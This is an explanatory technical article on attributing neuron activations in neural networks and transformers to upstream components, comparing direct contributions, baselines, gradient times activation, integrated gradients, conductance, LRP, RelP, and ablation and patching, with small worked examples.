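# Attribution of neuron activations to upstream components in neural networks

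## What it means to attribute a neuron's activation

A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function, called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. Attributing an activation means dividing it among the earlier parts of the network that produced it.

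The target neuron is the neuron under study. An upstream component is any earlier neuron or part of the input that can affect the target. For a given input, an attribution method scores each upstream component by its share of the target's activation. The components whose scores pass a chosen threshold form the attribution set.

Attribution can help interpret polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so that a high activation doesn't show which kind is present. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, and they separate the two by looking at which neurons in the layer below drove it. Attributions are also used to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components (nodes) and connections (edges) that reproduces most of its behaviour on some task. Arora, Wu and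 colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model matched verbs to their subjects. Attribution can also be used to check whether a neuron with a familiar meaning was activated in the usual way.

### One neuron, two inputs

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer as two steps, a weighted sum and then a nonlinearity:

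$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j)$$

Neuron $j$'s value before the nonlinearity, $z_j$, is exactly the sum of the bias and one term, $w_{ji}x_i$, for each input $x_i$.

Take a target neuron with three inputs and $z = 2u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - 1$. Let its activation function be the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two different inputs to the network, A and B, give the following:

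| Input | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Term from $u_1$ | Term from $u_2$ | Term from $u_3$ | Bias | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0, 3.5, 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |

The target's activation is 2.5 on both A and B, so it is not enough to tell them apart. Most of the value comes from $u_1$ on A, but all of it comes from $u_2$ on B. With a threshold of 1, the attribution set is {$u_1$, $u_2$} on A and {$u_2$} on B.

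After the ReLU, the three terms no longer add up to the change in activation. With all three inputs at zero, $z$ is −1 and the activation is 0. The activation on A is 2.5 higher than that, but the terms add up to 3.5. Removing the inputs one at a time doesn't fix this. Setting $u_1$ to zero lowers $z$ to −0.5 and the activation to 0, a decrease of 2.5, although the term was 3. Setting $u_2$ to zero lowers the activation by 1, and setting $u_3$ to zero raises it by 0.5. These three changes add up to a decrease of 3, which matches neither 2.5 nor 3.5. Attribution methods differ largely in how they handle such mismatches.

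### Supplying a value, changing it, and computing it the same way

When attributing a neuron's activation, it is easy to confuse three questions: which components supplied the value, which components would change it if altered, and whether the network processes two inputs by the same computation.

On B, $u_1$ supplied nothing, yet increasing $u_1$ by 0.1 still raises the target by 0.2, as it does on A, because the weight is 2 in both cases. Sensitivity to small changes therefore doesn't distinguish A from B, even though they differ in what supplied the target's value. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05 \cdot x_1 + 10 \cdot x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. If the person puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final capital and the second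 only 10,000, but an extra unit of money in the second adds almost ten times as much to the final capital as it would in the first.

Conversely, an output can depend crucially on an input yet barely respond to small changes in it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses this effect, called saturation. For example, if a unit's output stops rising at 1 and its input is 2, the input accounts for the whole output, but changing the input slightly has no effect.

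The table doesn't settle the harder question of whether A and B go through the same computation. They do in the sense that the same weights and formula apply to both, but A reaches 2.5 mainly through $u_1$ and B mainly through $u_2$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both carry the signal of a single neuron further back, the two inputs differ in their immediate contributors but share a source. If $u_2$ is itself polysemantic and activates for unrelated reasons on A and on B, the one contributor they share doesn't indicate a shared process. Similar attribution sets are therefore at most evidence of a similar computation, and experiments are needed to determine how good that evidence is.

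In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and the scores become causal only under further assumptions. Researchers studying the inside of a network are in a better position because they can intervene directly, for instance by patching, which means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input.

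### The same split in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for this vector as it passes through the layers. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs.

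Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), and the neurons sit in the MLP layers. The same neuron runs separately at every token position, so an activation always belongs to a neuron at a position. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the stream. Heads move information between positions. For each position $t$ a head computes weights $A_{ts}$ over the positions $s$ up to $t$, its attention pattern, and adds to the stream

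$$h_t = \sum_s A_{ts} \, W_O W_V x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$ and $W_O W_V$ is a fixed linear map. The attention pattern settles where information comes from, and the linear map settles what gets copied.

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, after a normalisation step that divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, $\sigma$. Since the stream is a sum, the neuron's value before its nonlinearity is a sum too:

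$$z = b + \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c w \cdot o_c$$

Here $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $o_c$ is what component $c$ added to the stream at that position, with $c$ running over the embedding, every earlier head and every earlier neuron. A neuron in layer 20 thus has an itemised account that reaches straight back to layer 1. The entry for a head divides further, into one part per source position. (In newer models such as Llama 3, each MLP neuron multiplies two such sums together, one of them after a nonlinearity, so the split holds for each factor and not for the product.)

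The exact split explains less than it seems to, because it treats $\sigma$ and the attention patterns as given numbers, when both depend on the input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the sum holds once the run is over but does not guarantee what follows from a change. Adding a vector to the stream at one layer does not simply shift the later stream by that vector, since every later layer recomputes its output. The note adds that a network without any residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. That seems right, and it means the exact split shows only what supplied a value.

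Normalisation may matter less in practice than some of the other obstacles. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that patching any one component of a model with 70 billion parameters changed the final normalisation factor only slightly, though they caution that this may not hold for zeroing out components in the last few layers. Cancellation is a harder problem. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier components wrote, in which case the attribution lists a large positive and a large negative contribution that together have no effect on the target. Depth is also a problem, because attributing an activation to an earlier neuron leaves open what drove that neuron, and each step back crosses another nonlinearity.

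### Hidden neurons and outputs

Most attribution research explains a model's output, usually a logit, the raw score the model gives to a class or possible next token. The same mathematics applies to a hidden neuron. Ancona and colleagues define attribution for "a specific target neuron", which in classification is usually the output for the correct class but does not have to be. One can cut the network off at a hidden neuron and treat what remains as a complete network with that neuron as its output. Dreyer and colleagues do this for a neuron in an image model, with the layer below as the inputs, and Arora and colleagues do it for pairs of neurons in a language model.

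Explaining what caused a neuron's activation is different from measuring how much the neuron matters to the output, which is what Dhamdhere and colleagues do. A neuron can have a high activation that later layers hardly use, so even a perfect account of its causes would explain almost nothing about the model's answer. Arora and colleagues combine the two measurements by multiplying the fraction of the target neuron's activation that a source neuron accounts for by the target neuron's own score for the output.

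Once the normalisation factor is fixed, a logit is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so its direct contributions add up. A hidden neuron's activation is also harder to attribute because the neuron applies a nonlinearity to its summed input. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, there is no activation to divide among upstream components, even if its input includes large positive and negative terms.

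### Baselines

Every "removal" above meant setting something to zero, which is only one possible reference point, or baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method needs a baseline, whether or not it is stated. Common choices are all zeros, the average over the data, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the target's value minus its value at the baseline. Changing the baseline therefore changes the total being attributed as well as how it is divided.

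In the two-input example, $u_1$ is inactive on B, so it contributes nothing there when contributions are measured from zero. Measured from input A, the scores on B are −3 for $u_1$, +2.5 for $u_2$ and +0.5 for $u_3$, so $u_1$ has the largest score in absolute value. The scores add up to zero because the activation being attributed is the same on both inputs.

For images, a zero baseline can be interpreted as a black picture, but zero is harder to justify inside the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an internal component, and lists substitutes that researchers use: the component's average activation, its value on a contrasting input, or the constant that least harms the model's performance. None has proved best. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that different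 baselines can lead to very different attributions, and cites a comparison of zeros, several kinds of noise, blurred images and other baselines that found no best choice for the task. It is probably better to treat the baseline as part of the question ("compared with what?") than as a setting with a correct value. Scores compared across inputs should use the same baseline, because otherwise a difference between them may come from the baseline alone.

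### Direct and total effect

Lieberum and colleagues use a diagram to explain the remaining distinction, between direct and total effects. In it, component A feeds B both directly and through C. The direct effect of A on B is the effect that passes only through the connection from A to B. The total effect is the whole change in B when A changes, including any change that passes through C.

The terms in the earlier table are direct contributions. To see the difference, suppose that $u_3$ is itself a neuron driven by $u_1$, with $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - 1)$. This fits the values on both inputs. Now switch $u_1$ between 0 and its value on A, separately for each of its two routes to the target, and keep $u_2$ at 1:

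| $u_1$ as the target receives it | $u_3$ | Target before the ReLU | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Before the ReLU, the direct route contributes 3 and the route through $u_3$ contributes −0.5, which add up to the total effect of 2.5. After the ReLU, switching on only the direct route still adds 3, but switching on only the route through $u_3$ adds nothing, because the target's output is already zero. The total effect is still 2.5, so the remaining −0.5 belongs to neither route on its own. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this remainder an interaction, and write the total effect as the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction. They prove that the interaction is zero when everything downstream is a weighted sum plus a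 constant over the range in question. Real networks may not meet this condition, so the effects of the separate routes may not add up to the total effect.

The term "direct effect" has different meanings in different papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied gender bias in language models, measures how much of the influence of a change to the input text passes through a given neuron. This is the indirect effect, and the influence that bypasses the neuron is the direct effect. In circuit research, the direct effect is the neuron's own influence that goes straight to the target.

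In large models, a component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. Lieberum and colleagues traced how their 70-billion-parameter model picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the answer's logit, but direct and total effects were only somewhat correlated. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came almost entirely through later heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal can also disrupt later layers,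 because those layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss. Both experiments measured effects on the model's output rather than on a hidden neuron, but since the offsetting happens between layers, a hidden neuron with enough layers beneath it could well show the same gap between direct and total effects.

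## Computing attributions from gradients and relevance rules

Some attribution methods use derivatives instead of removing or changing parts of the network. The derivative $\partial T / \partial a_i$ is the rate at which a target's activation $T$ changes when an upstream activation $a_i$ changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, computes these derivatives for every upstream component in one backward pass from the target towards the input. Scoring all of these components therefore takes only one ordinary run of the network (a forward pass) and one backward pass, while removing components one at a time takes a new run for each.

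### Gradient times activation

The simplest score multiplies each upstream activation by its derivative:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial a_i}$$

Gradient-based attribution extends a practice from linear models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people debug linear models by looking at the product of each coefficient and its feature value, and that the gradient (the list of derivatives) is the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network.

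For the target neuron in the earlier example, the derivatives on input A are the weights, so the scores are the direct contributions of 3, 1 and −0.5. Their sum is larger than the activation because none of them includes the bias of −1.

Gradient times activation lacks completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that people want completeness because it makes each score a portion of the change in the output. Without it, scores can only be ranked against each other.

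By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying every input by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, then the gradient-times-input scores sum to $k$ times the output. A ReLU network without biases has $k = 1$, so its scores are complete, meaning they sum to the output. Biases break this property, and so do several standard parts of a transformer.

A wrong total would matter less if the ranking were reliable, but because of saturation, a component can also get a score of zero when it is responsible for everything. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input:

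$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function's output equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 above that. Changing $x$ from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives a score of $2 \times 0 = 0$. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

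The score can also overshoot the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss this with the unit $g(y) = \max(y - 1, 0)$. They put $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is actually 0, but overshooting does occur just above 1. At $y = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so multiplying $y$ by the gradient gives a score of 1.1, eleven times the output it is supposed to explain.

### Integrated gradients

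Both errors come from looking at the slope only at the input itself. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope over the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method averages the derivative along this path and multiplies the average by the change in $x_i$ from baseline to input.

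In the saturation example, $x$ increases from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. The score is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the total change in the output.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points. In the saturation example, ten evenly spaced points (0.2, 0.4, ..., 2) include four below the bend and one exactly on it, where most software takes the slope to be 0. This gives an estimate of 0.8, and twenty points raise it to 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations at 20 to 300 per input.

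Integrated gradients also makes the scores for the three-input neuron add up to its activation. As the inputs grow from zero to their values on A, $z$ rises from −1 to 2.5, and the ReLU switches on after two sevenths of the path. The derivatives are zero until then and constant over the remaining five sevenths, so the scores are about 2.14, 0.71 and −0.36, which add up to 2.5. On B, $u_2$ receives the whole 2.5.

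Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. It holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues list three more properties:

- An input on which the function doesn't depend gets a score of zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
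- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently their builders wired them ("implementation invariance").

Any path from the baseline to the input gives a method with these properties, and no other kind of method always has all of them. The straight line is the only single path that also always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

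Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but leaves open how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives the full value of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". The choice can still change an attribution set. If a neuron behaves like a minimum and needs two upstream components to be active at once, integrated gradients puts only one of them in the set, while Shapley–Shubik puts in both.

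Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That comparison attributed outputs to input features, but nothing suggests that the methods would agree more when applied to hidden neurons.

### Conductance, and the versions of integrated gradients for hidden units

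Integrated gradients assigns scores to the network's inputs. To score a hidden neuron $y$ that lies between the input and the target, Dhamdhere and colleagues split the derivative with the chain rule and keep only the part that passes through $y$. They call the result conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

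Without the sum over $i$, the formula gives the part of a single input's score that flows through $y$. The full formula is equivalent to multiplying each small change in $y$ along the path by the target's slope with respect to $y$ at that point, then adding the products.

Conductance inherits a form of completeness. If every path from the input to the target goes through a given layer, the conductances of all the neurons in that layer add up to the target's change from the baseline. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP layer, so the conductances of one MLP layer's neurons need not add up to this change. A complete attribution has to include everything in the stream at that depth.

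Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier by scoring its filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. On 100 images, they compared each filter's score with the drop in the output when they removed that filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. In a second test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy averaged over four sets of labels was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, it was 88% and 84%. The second test seems to support conductance better, although it measures how informative a filter is about a class of images, not what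 produced a value on one input.

Later work mostly uses other extensions of integrated gradients to hidden units, which give different results from conductance and from each other. Arora and colleagues describe the differences in an appendix to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. IG-inputs averages the slope along the path, then multiplies it by the neuron's total change. This approximates conductance well if the neuron changes at a steady rate along the path. IG-activations treats the neuron as an input, moving it from its baseline value to its actual value while the network otherwise runs on the original input.

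A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute $y = x^2$ and $w = x$, and the target is $T = y \cdot w$, which also goes from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score of $y$ | Score of $w$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only conductance is complete here. IG-activations gives each unit full credit because each one alone could reduce the target to zero. This is reasonable to measure, but the scores are no longer shares of the activation. Saying that someone "used integrated gradients" on hidden units is therefore ambiguous unless the version is named.

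### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) builds conservation of the total into every step. It begins by giving the target an amount of "relevance" equal to its value. Then it works backwards, and at each layer it divides the relevance $R_j$ of unit $j$ among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} a_i}{\sum_k w_{jk} a_k} R_j$$

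For each unit $j$, the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Any bias must either count as another input and absorb some relevance, or be left out of the denominator. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as $R_i = a_i \rho_i$, where the propagation coefficient $\rho_i$ replaces the gradient. The procedure can stop at any layer.

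The formula above is the basic version, the 0-rule, and for a linear layer it gives the same scores as gradient times input. Two variants change the proportions slightly: the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to suppress weak and noisy contributions, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey list LRP with the ε-rule as a known equivalent of gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases. LRP therefore differs from gradient times input mainly in how it handles biases and nonlinearities other than ReLU, and a transformer has several such nonlinearities.

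### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, is a set of LRP rules for transformers. For each input, it replaces the network with a model that produces exactly the same activations on that input but has simpler derivatives. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built it to improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons.

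| Operation | What it computes | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sigma$ | holds $\sigma$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_s A_{ts} v_s$ | holds the weights $A_{ts}$ constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ | holds $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ constant |
| Product inside a gated neuron | $g \cdot u$ | halves the gradient through each factor |

Euler's theorem explains why normalisation needs a rule. Doubling the residual stream also doubles $\sigma$ and leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so $k = 0$ and the ordinary scores add up to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. Treating $\sigma$ as a constant makes the operation linear, so the scores add up correctly. Holding the attention weights constant likewise makes a head's output linear in the vectors $v_s$ that it copies from each position.

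The SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. At $z = 2$ its value is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. At $z = -2$ its value is −0.24, but gradient times input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The SiLU multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that number as fixed. Gradient times input then gives the SiLU's actual values, 1.76 and −0.24.

The half rule applies to gated neurons, such as those in Llama 3, which multiply two sums. If the sums are $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, their product is 6, ignoring the SiLU. The derivatives with respect to $g$ and $u$ are 3 and 2, so multiplying each factor by its derivative gives it a score of 6, for a total of 12. Here $k = 2$, and without a correction the attribution would double every time a path went through a gated MLP. Halving both gradients gives each factor a score of 3, so the scores add up to the product.

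With these rules in place, the score is again an activation times a derivative:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial T^{\text{replacement}}}{\partial a_i}$$

Arora and colleagues prove that the rules make the scores complete without averaging over a path. Completeness means that the scores of all residual stream coordinates, across every token position in a layer, sum to the output logit, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADAG*, a later paper on describing circuits automatically.

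The guarantee requires components without biases, and the formulas that Arora and colleagues give for Llama contain none. RelP's treatment fails on the saturation example, which contains constants. At $x = 2$ the ReLU outputs 0, so the fixed multiplier is 0, $x$ gets a score of 0, and the constant 1 gets the entire score. The guarantee also assumes a baseline of zero. Researchers often use a contrasting input instead and replace $a_i$ with the difference between its values on the two inputs. But the replacement model matches the network only on the original input, so the scores may not add up to the real change in the output.

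RelP also violates implementation invariance, as LRP methods generally do. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that LRP fails this axiom, citing Sundararajan and colleagues. Under the half rule, for example, the attributions for a product of three numbers, $abc$, depend on the order of multiplication. If the network computes $(ab)c$, the rule gives half of the value to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$. If it computes $a(bc)$, $a$ gets half instead. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each number a third in both cases.

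Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a defect when a method gives different scores to two equivalent networks, because training could arrive at either one for accidental reasons. Someone who studies the inside of a network has less reason to object, since two networks with the same outputs may compute them differently, and the scores should then differ. Still, the half rule also gives different scores when only the order of multiplication in $abc$ changes, which is hardly a difference worth detecting.

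### From one neuron to another

All of this carries over to pairs of neurons. For a source neuron $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target neuron $t$ with activation $a_t$, the weight of the edge between them is

$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

with the derivative taken in the replacement model. It estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source. The source can also be an input token, in which case the score sums the products over the coordinates of the token's embedding. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use these token scores to describe what a neuron depends on. They found that in later layers most of a neuron's attribution goes to the special token that opens every text, and they left that token out. This is sensible, but it means that the remaining scores no longer account for the whole activation.

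By default, the derivative in the edge formula covers every route from source to target, including routes through neurons in the layers between, so the score estimates the total effect. To estimate the direct effect, researchers stop the gradient at the intermediate MLP layers by treating those layers' outputs as constants during the backward pass. The score then includes only routes that go along the residual stream or through attention heads.

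The earlier example with $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - 1)$ shows the difference. On input A, $u_1$ is 1.5. Increasing $u_1$ raises the target at a rate of 2 directly and lowers the target at a rate of 1 through $u_3$, so the full derivative is 1 and the score is 1.5. Stopping the gradient at $u_3$ gives a derivative of 2 and a score of 3, which matches the direct effect found earlier by switching $u_1$ on and off. The total effect found by switching was 2.5, which is 1 more than the full-gradient score. This gap comes from the bias inside $u_3$, which gradient times activation leaves out. Integrated gradients, moving $u_1$ from 0 to 1.5, gives 2.5.

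### Integrated gradients against RelP

The formal properties don't show which method picks out the components that matter. Arora and colleagues compared the two on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using a subject–verb agreement benchmark with four sentence patterns. Each example pairs two sentence beginnings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", which call for "have" and "has". They attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so this experiment traces the model's output and not a hidden neuron.

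For each pattern, they averaged every neuron's score over 300 training pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit. On 40 held-out pairs, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference survived, which is the circuit's faithfulness. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and checking that little survived. (The circuit literature calls this second measure completeness, which has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

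RelP reached nearly perfect results on both measures with about 200 neurons, and integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also used one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. The comparison used IG-activations, the version of integrated gradients that gave a sum of 2 in the toy example, so it doesn't show that RelP would beat conductance. RelP still did better than IG-activations when the researchers withheld the contrasting sentences and used a baseline of zero.

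Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps for circuits made of learned features, and somewhat more faithful for circuits made of neurons. Two groups have therefore found an advantage for RelP on neurons, though both used the same grammatical task.

The advantage doesn't clearly extend to larger components. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Its score is the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as the best method that uses ordinary gradients. Arora and colleagues nonetheless describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, and they reported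 only its best-performing variant. The scores also differed between versions of integrated gradients. IG-inputs averaged 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16, and on one set of science questions they scored 0.11 and 0.30.

To compare methods for scoring edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the candidate edges between them by integrated gradients, by RelP with all routes included, and by a direct-effect version of RelP that stops gradients at intermediate MLPs. The direct-effect version did best at every circuit size. It kept more than 80% of the model's behaviour with 10% of the candidate edges. The paper gives the edge formula for IG-activations but labels the integrated-gradients method in this comparison as IG-inputs.

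It makes sense that direct effects did better than total effects here. A total effect includes influence that travels over other edges, so a pair of neurons can get a high score even if their direct connection carries little and cutting it changes almost nothing. This is a good reason to use direct effects when drawing a graph of connections, but not necessarily when measuring how much a distant neuron matters to the target.

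### What freezing leaves out

RelP's attributions sum cleanly because it treats some of what the network computes as fixed, most importantly where each head attends. Suppose a head copies a name from earlier in a sentence to the current position, and a neuron there activates in response. RelP traces the activation back to the name. But something also made the head attend to that name rather than another, perhaps the verb at the current position. That influence acts through the head's queries and keys, the vectors from which it computes its attention weights. RelP stops gradients on those paths, so it attributes none of the activation to the verb's effect on where the head attends.

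In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues say they haven't yet studied attribution through queries and keys for MLP neurons. Some evidence also suggests that RelP works least well for attention. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked their scores against actual patching, RelP improved on ordinary gradients less for attention layer outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They suggest that analyzing attention's gradients more closely and choosing rules more carefully could help.

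Gates pose a similar problem. In a gated neuron, the SiLU multiplies $g$ by a number that rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as $g$ goes from −2 to 2. An upstream component that increases $g$ therefore also opens the gate further, but RelP credits it only for adding to $g$. If the gate is nearly closed, the neuron's activation is close to zero, so there is little to distribute and the components that closed the gate barely appear in the attribution.

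Unlike RelP, ordinary gradients and integrated gradients include a component's effect on attention weights and gates. But they combine it with the component's other effects in a single score, which doesn't show whether the component supplied the content or affected where the content came from. RelP scores cover only the content, so two inputs can produce the same attribution set even when different components set the attention weights and opened the gates.

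## Testing attributions by intervention

The scores described so far come from runs of the network and their derivatives. A high score doesn't guarantee that changing the component would change the target, so the direct test is to change the component and measure the effect on the target.

### Ablation and patching

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a stand-in value and recomputes everything that comes after it. Researchers mostly use three kinds of stand-in:

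- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on another input, drawn at random, and usually averages the result over many draws.

Activation patching also takes the replacement value from another input, but the researcher chooses that input. It usually differs from the original in only one detail.

In the earlier example, input A gives $u_1 = 1.5$, $u_2 = 1$ and $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - 1) = 0.5$, and the target neuron's activation is 2.5. Suppose that $u_1$ averages 1 over the dataset and equals 2 on another input.

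| Replacement for $u_1$ | $u_3$ when recomputed | Target's activation | Target's activation with $u_3$ held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (mean) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 (other input) | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

The third column gives the results of ordinary ablation and patching, which measure the total effect of $u_1$. The last column comes from path patching, which changes a component only along chosen routes. To test the direct route, the researcher saves all activations on the original input, then recomputes the target with the new $u_1$ and the saved values of everything else. To test the route through $u_3$ instead, the researcher recomputes only $u_3$ with the new $u_1$, then recomputes the target with the changed $u_3$ and the original $u_1$.

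The total effect of changing $u_1$ is −2.5, −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the replacement. Zero is the riskiest of these replacements. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats earlier advice against using zero, which may lie outside the range that later layers normally receive and can break a model even when the replaced component is unimportant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts replacement values on a single scale. For a pair of contrasting inputs, a component's original value has a dose of +1, its value on the partner input has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it. Only the midpoint, 2, removes the difference between true and false. A dataset mean of 2.5 leaves half of the signal in place. Zero has a dose of −2, so zero ablation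 pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

### Measuring the model's output

The procedure is the same when the measured quantity is the model's output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with the language model GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Nanda ran the model on the corrupted prompt, patched in the clean residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the early layers, the patch raised this difference at the position of the second subject (the person giving the bag). Around layers 7 and 8, the effective position moved to the last word.

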